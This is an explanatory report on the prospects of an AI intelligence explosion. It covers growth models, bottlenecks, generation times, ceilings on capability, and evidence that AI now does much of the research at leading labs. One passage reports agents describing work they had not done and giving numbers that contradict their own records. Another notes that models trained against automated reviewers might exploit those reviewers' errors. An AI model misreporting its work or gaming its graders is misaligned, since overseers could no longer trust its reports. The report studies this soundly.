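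Davidson, Halperin and colleagues generalized the condition to any number of linked sectors. Their matrix lists how strongly each sector speeds up every other, and growth accelerates if its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. In the example, it is 1.1. The loops can run through technology, as when better software helps to design better chips, or through money, as when higher output funds more research.

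This is why only 5% automation in other sectors was enough for infinite growth in the simulation of fully automated software research. A small contribution from those sectors can matter a great deal if software is already close to the threshold, but much less if it is far below, so the result still depends on the uncertain estimates of r.

The economic links are hard to measure, and the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected is mixed. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and some companies have grown faster. But investors, rather than customers, have paid for most of the companies' spending, so the loop currently depends on expectations of future revenue. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity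 by only 1.4% over the next three years.

If AI doesn't speed up economic growth enough, companies may eventually be unable to pay for ever larger investments, however useful more chips would be. Another obstacle is local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These problems would weaken the economic loop even if AI systems became excellent researchers.

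Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth, as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Otherwise, a task that only people can do would hold back the rest, much as a fixed stock of chips does in the CES formula.

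## What happens if AI can do most AI research but not all of it?

AI systems may come to write all of a company's code, run its experiments and analyse the results while people still decide which questions are worth asking. The company would then have vast amounts of labour for most of its research, but hardly any more than before for choosing questions. How much faster its research progressed would depend on how badly it needed the work people still did.

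The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled partial automation of the whole economy. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and machines can do a growing share of them. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. As machines improve, their tasks become cheap, and the tasks left to people account for a growing share of total cost and limit how fast output grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

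Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of coding, running experiments and analysis, and 10 days of choosing what to test and judging what the results mean. If AI does the 90 days of work instantly, the project takes 10 days, and research goes ten times as fast. Making the AI faster at the same tasks would not shorten the project further. But if AI also takes over half of the remaining work, the project takes 5 days, which doubles the pace. Automating 50 of the original 100 days would also have doubled it.

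The limit is tenfold only if every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. A company might partly make up for scarce human judgement by trying many more ideas, and the limit would then be higher. Tadepalli, who applied the task model to AI research in October 2026, gives a general formula for it:

maximum research output = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the amount of human research labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With 90% of tasks automated, the maximum is 10 times what people could do alone if σ is 0, 100 times if σ is 0.5, and about 370 times if σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. He borrowed that value from a model of automation by Epoch AI because nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. We can therefore infer very little about the speed of research from knowing that AI can do 90% of the work, unless we also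 know how well the tasks can replace one another. Benjamin Jones similarly concludes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

### Why an explosion needs two kinds of progress

The formula gives the maximum research output with unlimited AI labour. A company with a fixed stock of chips has limited AI labour, so Tadepalli tracks both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute yields on those tasks.

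The table shows research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone, calculated from Tadepalli's model with σ at 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 100 times human labour | AI labour 10,000 times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55 | 99 |
| 99% | 101 | 5,050 |

Compared with the top left, making AI 100 times more efficient less than doubles output, because people still do a tenth of the tasks and can't keep up. Extending AI to 99% of tasks doesn't quite double output either, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Doing both raises output about 90-fold.

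To find out whether progress can keep accelerating, Tadepalli links both quantities to A, which in his model stands for the general level of AI technology:

share of tasks only people can do = A^(−μ)

efficiency = c × A^η

Here μ and η set how quickly capability and efficiency improve as the technology advances, and c is a constant. The rest of the model follows Charles Jones's equation, with the same λ and β. A software intelligence explosion then requires two numbers to be above 1:

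efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The efficiency returns, which are much like r, are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability returns are the same measure for the maximum in the earlier formula. The smaller of the two eventually determines the pace.

In this model, the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough.

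### What the time horizon adds

Tadepalli estimated that each year AI had become about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff at the leading companies had grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the two growth rates gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 9% a year to more than threefold. Only one of them measures the cost of running a finished model, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford.

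Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so the share that AI can do is harder to estimate. Tadepalli assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its METR time horizon and none longer. He used 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing to estimate how research work divides among tasks of different lengths. By his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

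The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software and the rest to more training compute. Software progress alone would then cut the human share of the work by about 70% a year. With σ at 0.61, this would raise the maximum research output about 20-fold a year, far faster than research staff grew. The estimated capability returns are therefore 3.45, well above 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

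Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

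The estimate of 3.45 for capability returns is not very secure. Tadepalli fitted the distribution of task lengths to only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Fitting it to tasks longer than one hour would lower the estimate to about 1.4, and so would setting σ to 0. Making both changes would lower it to about 0.5, and the work that only people can do would then hold back research.

The method also treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard for AI. METR rates its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task has about three. If AI struggles with some research tasks because they are vague, a longer time horizon on well-defined tasks won't necessarily mean it can do the vague ones.

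Finally, Tadepalli's model includes the inference compute that runs the AI researchers but not the compute for experiments or training, so a shortage of either could prevent an explosion that his simulations count. The model could also understate the chance of an explosion, because an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker on that task.

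### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Tadepalli's explosion requires AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe what happens if it doesn't. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, $60 million for steps that AI can help improve and $40 million for steps that it can't. If AI repeatedly halves the cost of the steps it can improve, the total falls from $100 million to $70 million, then $55 million, $47.5 million and $43.75 million. The first halving makes training 43% more efficient, but the next three add only 27%, 16% and 9%. However quickly AI halves that cost, training can never become more than 2.5 times as efficient, because the other $40 million remains.

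This is one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, and it ends once the work AI doesn't assist with makes up most of the cost. Someone who measured only the first halving or two could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a company can cheaply check whether a change worked, as with software that makes finished models run faster. It would help less with the basic design of a network, where a convincing test may require a large training run. A new spurt could begin if AI learned to improve the steps that had been holding progress back.

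Models could also improve unevenly across skills. In a narrow acceleration, progress speeds up in optimising AI and similar tasks, but not in abilities that the feedback loop doesn't need. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency at first makes models 0.5% better at managing a business, and later only 0.05% better. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while management skill improved more and more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could cause this. A program can score any number of attempts to speed up code, but there is no comparable supply of scored attempts at running a company.

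In September 2026, they thought a narrow acceleration was more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry would advance rapidly, while messier fields would progress slowly. This would be an enormous change, but it would not produce Good's ultraintelligent machine.

### The apple-picking model

Most models of automated research measure progress with a single number, so it doesn't matter whether an improvement was shallow or deep. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, keep the two apart. They compare AI agents to robots in an orchard that pick quickly but can't reach the high branches, whereas people pick slowly but can reach every apple. Each apple is a possible improvement to an algorithm. The share left on the tree is:

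h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and pick them ten times as fast as people do for the same money. The table shows the share of apples picked if a company spends its whole budget on either agents or people.

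| Spending | People only | Agents only |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $500,000 | 39% | 40% |
| $1 million | 63% | 40% |
| $2 million | 86% | 40% |

The agents look better than people in a test with a small budget and much worse in one with a large budget. A company does best by using agents first and switching to people once the easy improvements have nearly run out. Each new generation of agents then brings a jump in progress, after which people continue at their old rate. In the standard models, by contrast, better AI speeds up research permanently.

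Cunningham and Shetty supported the model with results from early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training program for a small language model. In two days it found about 20 that worked, and together they cut training time by roughly 11%. Karpathy had missed them himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, people had invented a new rule for adjusting the weights that cut training time by 21%. Other developers later used the rule in far larger models. The AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1% each. They estimated that agents could advance a well-studied algorithm by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work, and that running a second agent would not double the gain.

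Cunningham and Shetty represent recursive self-improvement by having the robots grow taller as they eat apples. Suppose a new model can reach 5 percentage points more of the tree than the last one. If the apples in that strip improve the next model enough to reach another 6 points, and the one after that another 7.2, the process sustains itself. If the next gains are only 4 points and then 3.2, and they keep shrinking at that rate, the robots never gain more than 25 points in total. The outcome depends on how many apples hang just above the robots' current reach. A dense patch could start an acceleration, but a bare patch higher up could stop it until people picked enough of the apples above to get the robots past the gap.

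Unlike Tadepalli's model, this one allows for agents that are plentiful and cheap but run out of improvements they can find. But, as Tadepalli points out, it ignores how much AI labour a company can afford. Nobody has mapped how improvements are distributed on the real tree, so we can use the model to explain how the loop could stall, but not to predict whether it will.

### Does progress depend on checkable answers?

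The easiest improvements for AI to make may be those that a program can check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-improvement "is only as real as its verification". Reinforcement learning depends on scores, and an automated search needs them to select which changes to keep. AI research offers many such scores, including how long a training run takes and how much a finished model costs to run. But researchers can't use a simple score to decide which question to study, what evidence would settle it or when to abandon an approach.

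Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was whether engineers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables has become less accurate because its data have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with rented chips, web access and $3,000 of credit for running models. Researchers from the original teams then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

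The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

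The agents' problems began when early tests went badly. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for was impossible. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

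A copy of the model reviewed the drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying something new. This suggests that AI may be better at judging open-ended research than at doing it. If so, developers could use its judgements to train AI to do better research. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good a judge.

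*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) provides a fairer test of AI reviewers, because it includes accepted papers as well as rejected ones. Its automated reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers, although the two figures come from different sets of papers. Guessing would score 50%, so neither kind of reviewer is a reliable guide to good research. A model trained to score well with such a reviewer might learn to exploit its mistakes.

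Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, which they had spent months developing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since.

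Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested some of these newer models on a larger set of problems, mostly in physics, chemistry and quantum computing. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a good one would have to achieve. Nine agents attempted all 15, and none of the 135 results met every condition. In 114 cases the agent failed an honesty check, most often because it described work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 attempts, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra also graded the attempts, which is a reason for caution about its lead.

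A program can check a paper's numbers against the experiment's records, so developers can probably train much of this dishonesty out of agents. Poor judgement about what to study may be harder to fix. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers on them. AI reviewers thought the papers might suit a workshop but not a main conference, and rated their novelty low.

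### Could narrow gains spread?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The three, who all worked on the NeurIPS study, expect AI to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will end in superintelligence.

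Agents do far better on tasks with a score to improve than on open-ended ones. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company Prime Intellect reported in May 2026 that its agents had beaten its human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model, a type of task on which AI had made only minor contributions a few months earlier. But AI is also improving on open-ended tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from the year before.

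It is also unclear how much open-ended research the feedback loop needs. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that progress at the leading companies may come mainly from improving well-specified scores. The history of AI offers mixed evidence. Automated researchers could have tested many of the past improvements in training data, but the Transformer was a much less obvious step.

In response to the worry about narrow progress, Cunningham and colleagues say that its gains may spread. A system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. Models built on that algorithm could pick up the messy skills that earlier models lacked, which would broaden the acceleration.

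This is speculative, and such an algorithm may be very hard to find. But researchers can try to measure how efficiently a system learns, as Chollet did with his puzzles, so agents searching for a better learning algorithm would have a goal they could check. If they can find one this way, they won't first need good judgement about open-ended research. If it instead takes the kind of rethinking that the agents in the NeurIPS study failed to do, people will have to do that rethinking, and the loop will keep running at their pace.

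## How quickly could generations follow one another, and where would growth stop?

Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI running on them takes over the research that makes them faster. After one doubling the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

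In a simplified version of a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), computers become infinitely fast after four years. In the original model, computing power per dollar doubles every four years while only people do the research, and faster once society also buys artificial researchers. If each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have together, computing power per dollar becomes infinite in about 5 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes about 21 years.

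Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted that research capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years rather than become infinite.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the infinity follows from much weaker assumptions. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) assumes that computers add to the world's knowledge in proportion to their total power, and that knowledge improves the computers. If total power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total power rises with the square of knowledge and becomes infinite on a definite date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

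### Why the steps have to shrink

These models are continuous, like the growth equation based on Jones's work, so every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that real feedback loops move in steps. Before a new AI system can contribute, someone has to design it, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time.

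A continuous equation describes growth well enough when the steps are very short. For example, when a microphone picks up sound from a speaker 30 metres away, the noise gets louder in jumps about a tenth of a second apart. Generations of AI models are months apart, so the steps may matter more.

Suppose an AI's capability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per month. If growth is continuous, A becomes infinite after one month. If the AI instead gains A² in a single step at the end of each month, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the first five months. A is still finite after a year, because it has grown by only 12 finite steps.

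Larger gains wouldn't change this. The only way to reach infinity by a certain date is to fit infinitely many steps in before it, so the steps have to shorten towards zero, and quickly enough. Ord states this as a theorem. If Tₙ is the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings, capability reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if:

Σ Tₙ < ∞ and Σ ΔAₙ = ∞

In words, the generation times must add up to a finite number, while the gains must add up to infinity.

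The time each generation takes can shrink towards zero while the total time still grows without limit. The table compares two schedules, in which the nth generation takes either 1/n years or 1/2ⁿ years.

| Generations completed | Years taken with steps of 1/n | Years taken with steps of 1/2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 5.2 | just under 1 |
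| 1 million | 14.4 | just under 1 |

In the middle column, the millionth generation takes only about half a minute, yet the total time grows without limit. In the right-hand column, infinitely many generations fit into one year.

The size of the gains matters little to whether capability becomes infinite. With steps of 1/2ⁿ years, capability reaches infinity within a year even if each generation adds just one point. It stays finite only if the gains shrink so fast that their total is finite, as when each gain is half the previous one. With steps of 1/n years, Ord points out that capability (A) stays finite on every date even if each generation multiplies it by 2^A. Starting from 1, A would go to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number more than 600 digits long.

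In practice, nobody could tell whether the steps were shortening fast enough to allow a singularity. If they shorten slightly faster than 1/n, as 1/n^1.01, they add up to about 101 years, so a singularity is possible. But the first million generations would take 13.5 years, compared with 14.4 under 1/n, and measurements of AI progress are far too rough to distinguish the two schedules.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

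In Jones's equation there is nothing between exponential growth and a singularity. Moravec found a gap between them in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), when he multiplied the usual rate of exponential growth by a factor that rises slowly:

dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)

Starting from 1, x reaches 5.6 after one unit of time, 595 after two and about 195 million after three, compared with 2.7, 7.4 and 20 under ordinary exponential growth. However, x never becomes infinite. If the factor in brackets is squared, the singularity returns and x becomes infinite after one unit of time.

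Ord argues that recent work on intelligence explosions has neglected this kind of growth. In continuous models it is a narrow exception, and a small change in how quickly ideas get harder to find could produce a different kind of growth. But once generations have a minimum length, the category includes every process in which the gain per generation rises more than proportionally with capability. Ord therefore considers it the default form of explosive growth.

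A rising growth rate therefore doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. If capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it grows about 310-fold in a year but is finite on every date. Falling doubling times don't prove it either. If each generation takes a month and raises capability from A to A + A², doubling times fall but capability is still finite on every date. Starting from A = 1, the first doubling takes a month, while the fifth generation brings nearly 11 doublings, or about one every three days.

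Ruling out a singularity may offer little reassurance, because growth without one could still be 310-fold in a year. The more useful result is that generation time limits how explosive growth can be. Companies can measure generation time far more easily than intelligence, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report it, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

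### How short can a generation get?

Generation times in AI development range from seconds to decades. An AI agent can change the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. According to Chan and colleagues, a leading training run can take three months or more. Better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction that take years. In Ord's slowest example, finding a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades.

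The fastest self-improvement loops probably produce the smallest gains. An agent that keeps redesigning its own tools may improve somewhat, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself never changes. Large gains seem to require training, at least with current methods.

Training has taken up only a small part of each generation. In March 2025, Tom Davidson put the gap between leading models at one to two years, although the training runs took only about three months. Suppose a new model takes 15 months of research and 3 months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the generation shrinks from 18 months to 4.5, and training takes up two-thirds of it. Even faster research could then save at most another 1.5 months, so a generation would still take at least three months unless training got faster too.

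Eth and Davidson propose several ways to reduce the delay from long training runs. Developers could improve an existing model with better tools, better prompts and short rounds of fine-tuning, or learn to modify parts of a trained model directly. They could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, for example, a company can cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train the new model with ten times as much effective compute. Companies would have good reason to do so, because when progress is very fast, a model that took months to train would soon be out of date.

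Chan and colleagues also suggest training models more efficiently and post-training the same model repeatedly. But they found no direct evidence on how strongly slow processes would limit progress, and they are unsure how much these workarounds can help.

Davidson tried to estimate the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough note. In his central case, if new algorithms could be used without retraining, the pace of progress would double after every five doublings of software efficiency. With retraining, an AI company would need a sixth doubling to halve the length of its training runs, so the acceleration would take about 20% longer. This assumes that large numbers of chips can still work together efficiently on ever shorter runs.

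It also assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as AI takes over the research. If full automation arrives suddenly, while a run still takes 100 days, the delay is much longer. In one of Davidson's simulations of that case, retraining lengthened the time to infinite capability from 5 months to 16, or to 10 if runs initially took 30 days. Retraining therefore need not stop the loop, but it makes scenarios in which everything happens within weeks much less plausible.

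None of these workarounds reduces the generation time to zero. Ord thinks each loop could become considerably faster but would eventually reach a minimum length, because any improvement needs some time to take effect.

### Where are the ceilings?

Even with very short generations, growth stops when nothing is left to improve. The highest limit Ord lists is that of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unfair game, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Physical resources set a lower limit, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. The limits of particular technologies are lower still. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use its computing power far less effectively than some other kind of program.

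The process could also stop earlier because of shortcomings in the AI that started it. An intelligence explosion therefore might not end with an all-knowing machine, and two explosions might end at different levels.

The supply of data could limit AI capability at different levels in different fields. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. AI research partly avoids these problems because agents can learn from quick, checkable tests, but biology may depend on slower and more expensive experiments.

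A ceiling may give little warning. The usual equation for growth that levels off in an S-shaped curve is:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Here K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. When A is at 1% of the ceiling, it grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling. At half the ceiling, the growth rate is half of k, and at 90% it is a tenth of k. If capability initially doubles every month, it gets from 1% of the ceiling to 50% in less than seven months, so growth can look unlimited until shortly before it slows down.

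In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated how much further AI software could improve. They assumed that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10^28 operations, while a human brain uses about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. On these figures, AI training could become roughly 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They widened this to a range of 100 to 1 million times to allow for uncertainty.

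Human learning is probably not the limit either. The table lists the further gains that they thought possible.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| A smaller network with more experience than fits into a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the experience relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
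| Combining the advantages of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between about 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper figure to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning raises the range, so that software could become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient. Effective compute had recently grown about tenfold a year, so they took this to mean room for 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

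The comparison with human learning is the stronger half of the estimate, since people do learn with far less computation. But evolution developed the brain's hardware and its way of learning together, whereas software researchers would have to use existing chips. The estimated gains beyond human learning are mostly guesswork, as Davidson and Houlden admit. The largest comes from applying a rule for training language models to the brain, which may not follow it. For comparison, the largest historical gain they cite at a fixed level of performance is 100-fold over three years, for models as good as GPT-2.

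### How many years of progress could fit into one?

Davidson and Houlden used these limits in a simulation of a software intelligence explosion. At the start, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are as capable as the researcher and think 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays the same. They assumed this would immediately speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

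What happens next depends mainly on r, the returns to research effort. In the model, r falls steadily to 0 as software approaches its ceiling. If r starts at the median value of 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in doublings. Progress therefore speeds up over that first sixth and slows down over the rest.

The table shows how likely the simulation made different amounts of compression.

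| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. A year of progress here counts gains from both software and growing compute at their recent pace, and Davidson and Houlden took compute's share to be half. Making three years of progress through software alone would therefore take six years' worth of software gains at that pace. They thought that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require a radically new kind of AI, or far more room for improvement than they expected.

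Allowing for retraining barely changed the results, partly because the estimate of the initial speed-up already included training time. Assuming that AI takes over the research gradually raised the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one to about 30%.

The four-month figures are hard to reconcile with long training runs. At the recent pace, ten years of progress would raise effective compute ten-billion-fold, which is about 33 doublings. Fitting them into four months would require a doubling about every four days. If training still took three months, a company could finish only one new model in that time. The most extreme outcomes therefore require either very short training runs or enormous gains without retraining.

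The 60% figure also depends heavily on Davidson and Houlden's wide range for r, about 58% of which is above 1 on the logarithmic scale they used. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. Their broader conclusion is more believable: progress could be several times faster for a year without coming close to the explosion in days or hours that some earlier writers imagined.

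### From human speed to machine speed

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling on capability to describe an explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of the work. Generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generations reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
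4. Capability nears its ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each generation is 10% more capable than the last. With a new generation every three months, capability grows by 46% a year. If generations shorten to a week, it grows about 142-fold a year. Someone who measured progress while generations were getting shorter would see the growth rate rising and might predict a singularity, but the rate would level off once generations stopped getting shorter.

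The phases depend on each generation bringing the same percentage gain. If each generation instead added a fixed number of points, growth in the third phase would be linear. Ord considers the constant percentage quite plausible, but he has no measurements to support it.

He also warns that AI progress could become dangerous without any explosion. If AI progress became ten times as fast and then held that pace, the curve would keep its old shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of advances. Safety research and public institutions might not speed up to match. A company three months behind the leader would be behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace, which would make it much easier for the leader to pull away.

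## Are AI systems now building their successors?

By late 2026, AI was doing a large part of the work of building AI at both Anthropic and OpenAI. For this to be a feedback loop, AI's work must also make progress faster, and the faster progress must speed up further progress. A company could have AI write all of its code and advance no faster than before if writing code had never held it back. Progress could also double in speed once and then stay at the new pace.

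Most figures the companies publish support only the first claim. The best evidence for the second comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Very little direct evidence supports the third.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

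Research involves much more than writing code, so a more useful measure is how much research AI can carry out from start to finish. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by Anthropic's own numbers, Claude did almost none of the company's research work end to end in early 2026 and about a quarter of it, still under human supervision, by August.

OpenAI has published similar figures. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In more than half of the successful attempts at tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once.

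A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of those that involved answering technical questions, but only 29% of those that involved building the environments used to train and test models and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

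OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved. The figures would understate the agents' improvement if staff moved on to harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

People also still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the OpenAI researchers who worked on them. The post-training and safety researchers said people came up with all the main ideas and AI helped carry them out. Some pretraining researchers had worked out solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. So people were still designing most of each new model, even though AI was building much of it.

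### Can AI decide what to try next?

In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its best model did better than people 64% of the time, but this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better suggestion. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the person had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The test is useful for comparing one model with the next, which is how Anthropic uses it.

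*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. They designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and this kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

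If the result holds for the experiments that companies run, a fixed stock of chips would limit AIs doing research less than it limits human researchers. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the models' tasks, and deciding which problem deserves months of work is a different skill. The agents that attempted two unpublished NeurIPS questions were also given their topics, and they still gave up on promising approaches too early.

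METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to create something new. For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

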